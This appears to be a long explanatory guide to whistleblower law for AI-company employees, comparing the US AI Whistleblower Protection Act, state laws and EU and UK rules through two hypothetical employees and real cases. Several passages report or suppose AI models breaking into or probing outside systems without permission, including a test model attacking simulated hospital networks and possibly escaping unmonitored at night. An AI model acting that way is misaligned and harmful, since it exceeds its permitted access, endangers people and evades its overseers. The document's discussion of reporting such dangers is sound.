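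British law protects a worker who tells her employer if she reasonably believes that the information tends to show a danger. If she tells a regulator on the government's official list, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that regulator's field. This is close to the threshold formula, under which a step that could do more damage needs better evidence.

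### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, clause by clause

No U.S. federal law specifically protects private-sector workers who report AI dangers. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to change this, with co-sponsors from both parties.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers two kinds of problem. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that "could potentially allow" somebody to steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. That wording sets a low threshold. A memo like Leopold Aschenbrenner's, which warned that foreign governments could steal OpenAI's models, would have fit the definition well. Marek's memo would not clearly fit, because he is worried that a model might get out by itself, not that a person might take it.

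The other kind is an "AI violation", which can be a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The employee needs only a reasonable belief. For a failure to respond, that belief must cover the company's response as well as the danger, which gives employees one more reason to ask for a specific measure and keep the reply. Marek's manager has refused him a night shift, so Marek can point to a failure to respond. If he had never raised the matter, the company could say it had nothing to respond to.

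#### "Substantial and specific" danger

Congress took this phrase from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have already interpreted it. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post in 2003 that staff shortages were making parks and roads around the capital less safe. The government fired her. In 2008 a federal appeals court said in her case that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify. In 2010 the same court found that her warning about thin patrols and more accidents on a busy parkway met the standard.

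Courts have required something more definite than general alarm, which fits Bullock and Arnold's reading of the bill. However, Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe.

Marek's case is strong on timing, because the tests run every night, and fairly strong on seriousness. Likelihood is harder to show. In early 2026 his employer could have called an escape speculative, but that would be difficult now. Lau and colleagues report that in September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed further cases of their models breaking into or probing outside systems without permission, including, in OpenAI's case, US and Australian government websites. The law would have given the same warning weaker protection a year earlier, when it would have been most useful.

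Ines can name the product, the users at risk and the kind of harm, which may already be happening. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) uses chatbots that encourage delusions as an example of why the bill matters. Her company might try to use an exception for "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", such as a word processor. That seems a poor description of a chatbot, because the AI is itself the product.

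#### People, recipients and remedies

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added contractors, but the 2025 text already covered them. The ban on retaliation extends to the terms of "post-employment", wording that seems to fit threats against a former employee's equity.

Workers may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. They may also report to a supervisor or to "another individual working for the employer" who they reasonably believe has authority to act. The list does not include journalists or campaign groups. A court could find that an outside director does not "work for" the company, which would leave an engineer who writes to one unprotected. Congress could fix this by adding the word "director".

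An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. A successful employee would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. If Marek earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months, he would get $900,000 in back pay alone. California's fine for the same retaliation is at most $10,000.

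Under the bill, an employee must complain to the Labor Department before suing. That complaint follows the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which gives employees 90 days to file. The six-year period mentioned by Legal 500 applies to the later lawsuit. Unless Congress adds a different deadline for the complaint, an employee who waits a year to file it may be unable to sue.

The last clause prevents employers from using a contract to take away any of these rights. This includes agreements that force employees into arbitration, a private and usually confidential substitute for court, before they seek relief under the bill. Many American employees sign such agreements on their first day and, without the clause, could never bring their case before a jury.

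Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill doesn't pay rewards. This removes one possible motive for weak reports. But an employee who gives up equity to speak gets nothing unless the company retaliates and loses the resulting case.

### One warning under every law

Suppose Marek reports the unread mailbox to his manager and, after the refusal, to a suitable government authority. His belief is reasonable and no incident has happened. In each row of the table, he works where that row's law applies.

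| Law | Belief required | What the report must concern | Who can use it | Who may receive it | Does it protect Marek? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, danger clause | Reasonable cause to believe | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Supervisor, covered colleague with authority, state Attorney General, federal authority | Only if he has grounds to fear a disaster above the threshold |
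| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Reasonable cause to believe | A broken law or regulation, including SB 53 | All employees | Supervisor, colleague with authority, government agency | Yes, if the company's framework promises such monitoring |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Reasonable belief | A broken law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Supervisor, then a public body | Very likely |
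| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Good-faith belief | A broken law, or a substantial and specific danger | Employees | Supervisor, officer, board member, public body | Very likely |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Reasonable belief | Fraud or a breach of SEC rules | Staff of listed companies and their subsidiaries | Supervisor, colleague with authority, federal agency, Congress | Only if the company has misled investors about monitoring |
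| Dodd-Frank | Reasonable belief in a possible violation | A breach of securities law | Employees who have reported to the SEC | The SEC | Only if investors were misled and he wrote to the SEC before the retaliation |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Reasonable grounds to believe | A breach of listed EU law, including the AI Act | Nearly anyone with a work connection | Internal channel or competent authority | Probably, though the exemption for testing is a risk |
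| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Reasonable belief, with a stricter test for regulators | Danger to anyone's health or safety, a crime, a broken legal duty and others | Employees and many other workers | Employer, listed regulator | Yes, if an escape would probably endanger people and not just data |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Reasonable belief | A security lapse, a broken federal law, or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger | Employees, former employees, contractors | Supervisor, colleague with authority, agency, Congress | Probably |

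Marek doesn't need proof to be protected under any of these laws. Where he has trouble qualifying, the reason is the subject of his report, or whom he told and when. Evidence still matters indirectly in several rows, because to show that an escape could cause $1 billion in damage, or would probably endanger people, he needs to know things about the model that he may not be able to find out.

He can strengthen his legal position a good deal by making the memo specific. "Monitoring is inadequate" would give a lawyer very little to use. He could write instead: "Our published framework commits us to continuous monitoring of hazardous tests. Nobody has read the overnight alerts since 3 March. In testing, this model broke into copies of hospital networks, and if it got out at night it could do the same to real ones before anyone noticed. Please staff the night shift or stop testing overnight."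 This version identifies a broken commitment and a danger to people, and makes a request that the company can grant or refuse. He should mention the hospitals only if the model really did that in testing, because if he invents a detail, he may no longer have the reasonable belief that his legal protection depends on.

### The case against broader protection

Employers have some good reasons to want limits on these protections, including the risk to trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold raise this risk but think the Senate bill deals with it by protecting only reports made inside the company or to government officials. That seems right, although officials can leak too.

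A second worry is about people whose job is to look for dangers. Suppose a safety team of 50 writes 500 memos a year, each describing something that could go badly wrong. Under a broad law, almost every member has made a protected disclosure in the past few months. If the company dismisses one of them for poor work, it may have to defend the decision in court. Managers might respond by keeping weak employees, or by asking the team to put less in writing, which would be worse for safety.

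Companies could also react by telling their staff less. The former Meta researchers described tighter control over research after Frances Haugen's disclosures, and a developer that fears its employees can restrict who sees test results. If protection is easy to get, some people will also make unfounded reports to keep their jobs, as some participants in the Hamburg experiment seem to have done.

These are reasons to be careful about who receives a report and what grounds an employee needs, but they are much weaker reasons for a high threshold like SB 53's. A minimum of 50 deaths screens reports by the size of the feared disaster, not by whether the fear is well founded. Somebody with poor evidence can meet it by alleging 10,000 deaths, while a careful engineer who writes "perhaps 20 people" loses protection. A firmly applied reasonable-belief test would be a better way for legislators to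 reduce unfounded reports.

The case for limiting protection to certain employees is stronger. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledges that the people responsible for safety incidents are probably best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. But the person who notices the unread mailbox may be a contractor or a night-time systems administrator. The law doesn't need to exclude these people beforehand, because an investigator can take expertise into account after reading the report.

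Bullock and Arnold also argue that protection places little burden on companies, because they only have to refrain from retaliating. This understates the cost of defending against claims that turn out to be unfounded. But protection is still a light burden compared with mandatory audits or licensing, and it gives governments information they would otherwise have trouble getting.

### Congress and the question of state laws

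In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold thought Senator Chuck Grassley's AI whistleblower bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. It had met no substantial opposition from industry. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, announced that 22 groups had written in its favour to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the committee responsible for it. The bill had still not become law at the start of December 2026.

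The bill's sponsors have tried two ways around the delay. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. A proposed amendment may not be adopted, and negotiators can remove it even if a chamber adopts it. In late September, according to Legal 500, Grassley tried to pass their standalone bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop.

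The attempt failed, and Legal 500 does not report who objected or why. Lau and colleagues write that Republican senators blocked the fast-tracking of two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's may have been one of them. Without a stated reason, the failure is poor evidence of opposition to whistleblower protection itself. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties objecting to a series of bills on quite different subjects in the Senate's last week before the election recess.

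This Congress has three more weeks of work, according to National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends will lapse and have to be reintroduced in 2027. Cassidy lost his primary and is leaving the Senate. Bernie Sanders is expected to take over the committee, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. A new Democratic majority may be more interested in the bill, but it will have many other AI proposals to consider.

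Some of those proposals would affect whistleblowers. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, included its own whistleblower protections, according to Sayidali and colleagues. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft was later divided into 11 bills. Its safety rules for the largest models became the FRONTIER Act. Two newer proposals are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before advanced models are released, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

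Laws like these would help someone in Marek's position even without a clause on retaliation, because each new duty creates another kind of breach that an employee can report. If government evaluators worked inside the company, he could also take his concern to them there.

A federal law could also remove protection by overriding state laws, which lawyers call preemption. The June draft would have suspended state laws on how companies develop AI models for three years. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports criticism from civil society, AI safety advocates and labour groups. Representative Lori Trahan's office told Saxena that the plan would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. By December the proposals had changed, and none of the three bills would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's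 article that month.

If preemption returns, employees would need to check its effect on more than the whistleblower sections. Suppose Congress cancelled SB 53's rules on safety frameworks but left section 1102.5 untouched. The section would still protect anyone who reported a broken law, but a developer that ignored its own framework would no longer be breaking one, so Marek would have no violation to report. Such a change would weaken New York's section 740 much less, because a worker there can report a danger whether or not any law forbids it.

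## Going to regulators, legislators, the press or the public

By August, Ines's board has not answered her memo, and Marek's manager still refuses to staff a night shift. Ines and Marek now have to decide whether to tell somebody outside the company.

Going outside the company is easiest to defend when the internal channels have failed. Ines has asked her manager, the head of safety, Compliance and the directors for a comparison that would take an afternoon, and nobody has run it. Her case for going outside would be weaker if the product team had run it and found no effect. She might still distrust the result, but the company would have answered her question, and an unwelcome answer doesn't by itself mean the internal channels have failed.

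She could also reasonably skip a channel controlled by the people her concern is about. If the chief executive had told the product team not to investigate, and Compliance reported to the chief executive, another memo to Compliance would mainly alert the chief executive to what she knew.

Marek's problem is time, because the tests run every night and a review that finishes in October won't help if a model gets out in August. When a danger is that close, an employee can reasonably tell the company and an outside authority on the same day.

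The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who go public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. It also protects people who go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent or that the authority is unlikely to deal with it, for instance because somebody may destroy the evidence. British law generally protects workers who go public only if they reasonably believe the information is substantially true and aren't acting for personal gain. SB 53 doesn't protect people who go public.

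### Reasons to stay away from the press

Marek's most persuasive fact is that nobody reads the alerts between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. A hacker could use that fact to choose when to attack. With many safety concerns at AI companies, the detail that makes a warning credible may also help a criminal or a foreign government.

Ines has to think about her users' privacy, since none of them agreed to have their logs used as evidence. The logs contain no names, but a delusion can be so particular that a user's sister would recognise it in a newspaper.

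A public warning can also frighten people more than the evidence justifies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applies Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems increasingly plausible because people keep hearing it. True and false warnings can both spread this way, so the size of the audience doesn't show whether a warning is right.

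And nobody can take a front page back if the comparison later clears the update.

These are good reasons for Ines not to call a journalist at 24%. They are much weaker reasons not to report confidentially to a public authority, which can keep Marek's detail secret and read user logs under legal safeguards. California, for example, exempts employees' reports under SB 53 from its public records law.

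The threshold formula gives a lower threshold for a confidential report than for going public. Suppose a confidential report has a one in five chance of getting the update withdrawn, which makes the expected benefit $30 million, and a false alarm costs the company $2 million in lawyers and staff time. Reporting is then worthwhile above a probability of 2/(30 + 2), or about 6%, compared with at least 57% for going public.

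### Who can obtain the missing evidence

Ines and Marek need someone who can make the company hand over evidence they can't get themselves. Several public bodies can do this, but each only on certain subjects.

| Recipient | Can they compel documents? | What they can do with incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Yes, by subpoena, even before suing | Investigate suspected breaches of SB 53 or of consumer law, and sue |
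| California's Office of Emergency Services | No, SB 53 gives it no such power | Receive reports of critical safety incidents and pass them to other authorities |
| SEC | Yes, once it opens a formal investigation | Investigate whether a company misled investors |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes | Investigate practices that deceive consumers or are likely to injure them |
| Congress | Committees can, individual members can't | Hold hearings, question witnesses and write letters |
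| EU AI Office | Yes, from developers of general-purpose models | Demand information, test a model and impose fines |
| Journalists | No | Find other sources, ask the company for its side and publish |

The FTC is the best fit for Ines. Federal law lets the agency act against a practice that is "likely to cause" substantial injury, so it doesn't have to wait for proof of injury. It can also order companies to answer questions without suspecting them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Deutscher (2026), in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*, reported a newer inquiry. A report about a chatbot's effects is more likely to reach somebody who understands it if the agency is already working on the subject.

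Marek should probably go to California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services isn't among the recipients that SB 53 names for employees who report a danger. Members of the public can use the office's reporting system, but it is for incidents, and Marek has only a danger to report.

The SEC is useful if the company told investors something untrue. If the penalties exceed $1 million, it can pay an informant 10 to 30% of the money it collects.

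In Europe, an employee can write directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. In November 2025, the Commission launched an online tool that accepts anonymous reports of suspected breaches (Cleary Gottlieb, *Whistleblowing in Focus*, 2026). An employee who reports anonymously should still check for follow-up questions, because an official who can't clarify a thin report may have to drop it.

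#### What a letter from Congress can do

In October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until independent oversight exists, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). A letter like this can embarrass a company into answering but can't force it to. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority party normally decides whether it does. An employee should therefore check which members sit on a relevant committee and whether their party controls it.

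It also matters whether anyone in the office receiving the report understands the problem. UntoldMag reports that William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that insiders needed a list of government contacts who would understand such reports and could act on them.

#### A subpoena may not be enough

California's dealings with OpenAI show the limits of these powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena later that month. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI sent back only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and published a detailed technical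 report and an independent one, and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for things the person suing believes but may not know first-hand. So a state government can also sue before it has proof. The lawsuit lets the state's lawyers demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge settles disputes about what the company must produce.

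Investigators can demand a document much more easily if they know it exists. Ines can't give the FTC the product team's data, but she can tell it that the company released the update in stages, which team holds the weekly counts, and when the system deletes old logs. An official could then ask for the right table before it is deleted. Marek could do the same with the mailbox's access records.

#### Journalists and outside evaluators

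Journalists can move faster than any agency and look into dangers even when no law has been broken. They can find a second source, ask an expert whether the story makes sense, and ask executives questions they would rather not answer. But they usually want documents or several people who agree, and Ines has neither.

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* counts 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which AI employees took this route anonymously over AI safety, more than all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. Companies also try to identify anonymous sources. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team built with access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages. The team used it to compare news stories with internal records and find which employees had seen the leaked information. Even a journalist who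 keeps a promise not to name a source may publish a detail that only a few people knew, which could help the company identify the source.

Since September, outside evaluators have been another possibility at some companies. Anthropic has committed to giving them permanent access, which would include desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, although the company could remove sensitive information. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has begun working with the evaluators.

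An evaluator with that much access could check a suspicion without a subpoena or a public accusation. But staff need clear rules about what they may tell the evaluator. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the firings were not about safety concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). An employee should get written permission before sharing anything confidential with an evaluator, even one who works on site.

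### What an employee may lawfully disclose

Nearly everyone at an AI company has signed a confidentiality agreement. These agreements are generally enforceable, and a company can sue an employee who gives its secrets to a newspaper. But the law limits companies' use of them to keep information from the authorities. SB 53, for example, bars agreements that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects.

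The SEC's Rule 21F-17 is older, and broader in that it applies to every employer, including private companies such as OpenAI. It prohibits anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that told witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss them without the legal department's approval, although the SEC knew of nobody the form had silenced. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private company, $225,000 over agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards.

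The rule protects only communication with the SEC. It doesn't permit an employee to send the same documents to the press, and it doesn't help if the danger has nothing to do with securities law.

#### The July 2024 complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024, about two months after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, whistleblowers from the company complained to the SEC that its agreements had illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. Among other things, they alleged that OpenAI required employees to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process.

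This complaint suited people with little proof of a technical danger. If the agreements said what the whistleblowers alleged, the wording was the evidence, and nobody had to show that an AI system was unsafe or that any particular warning had gone unheard.

It is hard to tell what the complaint achieved. AIWI found no public record of any action by the SEC. Five senators wrote to Altman that month, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed terms that could penalise people for raising concerns. In August Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. OpenAI's published policy now states that staff may report to agencies such as the SEC, but the company was already under pressure from the press when the whistleblowers filed.

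The January 2026 edition of a safety index cited by AIWI graded AI companies on whether they say that their agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI 0.

#### Trade secrets

Much of what an AI company's employees know could be a trade secret, including test results, training methods and security weaknesses. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in a court filing made under seal.

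The immunity covers reports of a "suspected violation of law", so it can protect someone without proof, but it excludes many of the things AI employees worry about because they aren't illegal. Marek can tell the Attorney General about the unread mailbox if his company's framework promised continuous monitoring. Without that promise, the immunity may not cover him, even if he tells the same official.

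Ines also has to find a suspected violation, perhaps of the rule that companion chatbots must have crisis protocols or of the FTC's ban on unfair practices. If she can't, she should leave trade secrets out of her report. She probably can leave them out, because "the company released the update in stages and hasn't compared the groups" reveals nothing about how the system works.

The immunity never covers disclosure to a journalist, and it doesn't protect someone who breaks into files to get a secret. It also doesn't explicitly address claims for breach of contract, so a company may still try to sue under the confidentiality agreement. Congress could close the largest gap by extending the immunity to reports of a substantial and specific danger.

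### Why legal advice comes first

Whether the law protects an employee can depend on the order in which they act, as Paul Somers learned when his company fired him before he had told the SEC. An employee who calls a reporter before consulting a lawyer may lose options that the lawyer would have kept open. AIWI recommends getting advice before raising a concern, even internally, and refers people to lawyers who work for free.

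The lawyer should be independent of the company and know whistleblower law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets Marek describe confidential details to a lawyer when he wants to report a suspected violation, and the conversation is normally privileged. The lawyer can then decide which details an agency needs. A lawyer can also file with the SEC for a client who wants to stay anonymous, and an anonymous informant must have a lawyer to claim an SEC reward.

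A lawyer who takes a share of SEC rewards has a financial reason to treat any safety problem as a securities case. Another may recommend silence because it is safest for the client, even if users continue to be hurt. Ines should ask how the lawyer is paid. She should also ask separately what is legal, what is risky, and what is most likely to get the comparison run, which isn't mainly a legal question.

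If Marek thinks a model may escape tonight, he shouldn't wait a week for an appointment. He can tell the security team plainly and immediately, because they can stop the test and warning them doesn't reveal any secrets outside the company.

### Shane Jones and images anyone could make

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, had evidence that other people could check in a minute. In December 2023 he found, while testing an image generator Microsoft had built on OpenAI's technology, Copilot Designer, that harmless prompts could produce violent or sexualised pictures. A request for a picture of a car accident could return one of a half-dressed woman beside the wreck.

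Jones reported this inside Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. When he heard nothing back, he published an open letter on LinkedIn, and Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. He then wrote to US senators. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the FTC and Microsoft's board that he had urged the company for three months to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. He also wanted Microsoft to stop rating the app as suitable for everyone.

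Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had robust internal channels for them. Within days it blocked some of the prompts that journalists had asked about, although others still produced violent images. The FTC doesn't appear to have taken any public action. AIWI records that Microsoft changed the product but never took it off the market, and that Jones still worked there.

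He only had to show that the tool made the pictures, and a reporter could confirm that by typing a few words. He didn't have to prove how many children had seen the pictures or how the pictures had affected them. This probably explains why Microsoft could fix part of the problem so quickly. Ines can't offer a reporter a similar test, because no single conversation would show that the update makes people worse.

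### Frances Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021. Her lawyers filed complaints with the SEC alleging that Facebook had misled investors, and she gave documents to Congress and the Wall Street Journal. The Journal began publishing its stories that September, and Haugen testified to the Senate in October.

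The best-known document was a 2019 slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook did not deny that the slide was real, but replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues and that some of the research relied on as few as 40 teenagers. It added that, for most of the problems studied, more of the girls who struggled with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

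Those are serious objections to the slide as evidence of harm. Asking girls whether an app makes them feel worse is a poor way to measure its effect, for much the same reason that Ines can't rely on a count of flagged accounts. But the documents were strong evidence of what Facebook's researchers had told the company. This mattered most for the SEC complaints, which depended on a difference between what the company said publicly and what it knew.

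Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13 shortly after the first stories appeared. Haugen may well have strengthened the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, since she testified to lawmakers in both places while they were working on the texts. She didn't start either law, because the European Commission had proposed the first in December 2020 and the British government had published a draft of the second in May 2021. AIWI is therefore too generous in crediting her with significantly influencing their introduction.

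The disclosure also had a cost for later employees, if the former Meta researchers are right about the tighter control that followed.

### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

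Coxon published no documents and described no particular failure. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He had worked there for four months and left two months before his equity vested, which is decent evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. He also still held equity in OpenAI.

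Some of Anthropic's own safety researchers publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* notes that he considered the risk from current models low. Their agreement makes it harder to dismiss Coxon as an eccentric, but it isn't independent confirmation, because colleagues have read the same memos and discussed the same arguments.

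Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. It also said it supported a lawful and verifiable way for companies to pace the release of powerful models. Both the accusation and the reply were general, and an outsider had no way to check either.

Coxon's argument was also familiar. Lichtenberg points out that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg thinks the difference was largely due to the public mood, since opposition to data centres had grown and politicians were more willing to listen.

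#### What changed after Coxon left

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, along with the plan for outside evaluators. Altman agreed the same day to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and on 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, as Lau and colleagues report. The timing alone does not show that Coxon caused all of this.

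The evidence for that is weak. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that Amodei's essay doesn't mention Coxon. Amodei attributes his change of mind to the speed of recent progress and the attack on Hugging Face. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, had already signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for pacing development. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published, but Anthropic seems unlikely to have worked out its whole plan in four days.

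#### Robinson's complaint about culture

In an Atlantic essay in October, David Robinson warned that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express. He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear was no longer safe, and that AI companies should learn from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds significantly more capable ones.

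Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports Robinson's view that OpenAI moved too fast for him to change its thinking from inside. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. In Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI adds that it is working more with external evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. OpenAI had announced a pause and its commitment on external evaluators before Robinson's essay appeared, so neither was a result of the essay.

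Somebody who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches can judge much better than an outsider whether the process was rushed, but readers still had to take his word for it. He could have made his claim easier to test without revealing secrets, for instance by saying how many days his team had to review each model, if his confidentiality agreement allowed that.

General warnings like these don't expose user data or security weaknesses, and a company will find it hard to sue over an opinion. They may also persuade lawmakers to pay attention to a whole industry, which a complaint about one image generator won't do. But a complaint about a company's culture gives an agency nothing specific to subpoena. For someone like Marek, who wants someone to read one mailbox at night, a report to the Attorney General would be more useful than a resignation letter about the fate of humanity.

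### Why famous cases overstate success

Going outside the company looks very effective in AIWI's 2026 review of whistleblowers at AI and technology companies. AIWI identified more than 70 cases and has published 22, six named and 16 anonymous. It found that all six named cases had some impact on the company. They include those of Haugen, Jones, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jack Poulson, who resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China that the company later abandoned.

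This doesn't mean an employee has a 100% chance of success. AIWI counts increased public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact, and almost any case famous enough to study has drawn some scrutiny. AIWI didn't ask the companies for their side, and it says it is uncertain how effective the resulting changes were.

The larger problem is how cases become known. Suppose 1,000 employees report outside their companies and 100 of them get their company to change something. If the public hears about half of the successes but only 1 in 100 of the failures, it will know of 50 successes and 9 failures. About 85% of the known cases will have succeeded, although the true rate was 10%.

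The whistleblowers' own outcomes varied more. Three of the six founded organisations, and Jones kept his job. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but he was still out of work when AIWI published the review. AIWI says his reports contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles.

Reviews of famous whistleblowers can also leave out successes. If Ines writes to the FTC, an official asks her company for the weekly counts, and the company quietly restores the old version, nobody will write a case study about her. Readers can therefore learn very little from these reviews about how often confidential reporting works, even though it is the option that people with incomplete evidence most need to know about.

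## Retaliation and how it is proved

Suppose the company fires Ines on 24 August and tells her that it is cutting costs. She doesn't have to show that the update hurts anyone, because the law requires only that her belief was reasonable. But she does have to connect the dismissal to her report, and most of the evidence about why the company chose her is in the messages and memories of the people who made the decision.

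### What each side has to prove

Claims under Sarbanes-Oxley, California's section 1102.5 and SB 53 follow much the same steps. Ines would have to prove four things, each on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not:

1. She made a report that the law protects.
2. The people who punished her knew or suspected that she had made it. An anonymous hotline makes retaliation less likely, but it also makes this step harder to prove.
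3. The company did something that harmed her. Dismissal plainly counts, and smaller things can too. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld a Sarbanes-Oxley award against Halliburton, which had revealed to a man's colleagues that he had reported the company to the SEC.
4. Her report was a contributing factor in the decision. It doesn't have to be the main reason.

If she proves all four, the company can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing without the report. It has to show this by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than hers.

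The difference can decide a case. Suppose jurors think it 80% likely that the report played some part in Ines's dismissal, and 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway. Ines wins, because 80% is more than half and 60% falls short of clear and convincing evidence. If she instead had to prove that she would have kept her job without the report, she would lose, because the jurors think that only 40% likely.

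European law helps the employee more at the fourth step. Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, if someone shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the law presumes that the report was the reason, and the employer has to prove that it had justified grounds. British law is stricter about dismissal, because the disclosure must be the main reason for it. For lesser punishments, the disclosure need only have materially influenced the employer. British employees can also ask a tribunal within seven days of dismissal to keep their pay going until the case is heard, if they are likely to win.

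### Murray v. UBS and Lawson v. PPG

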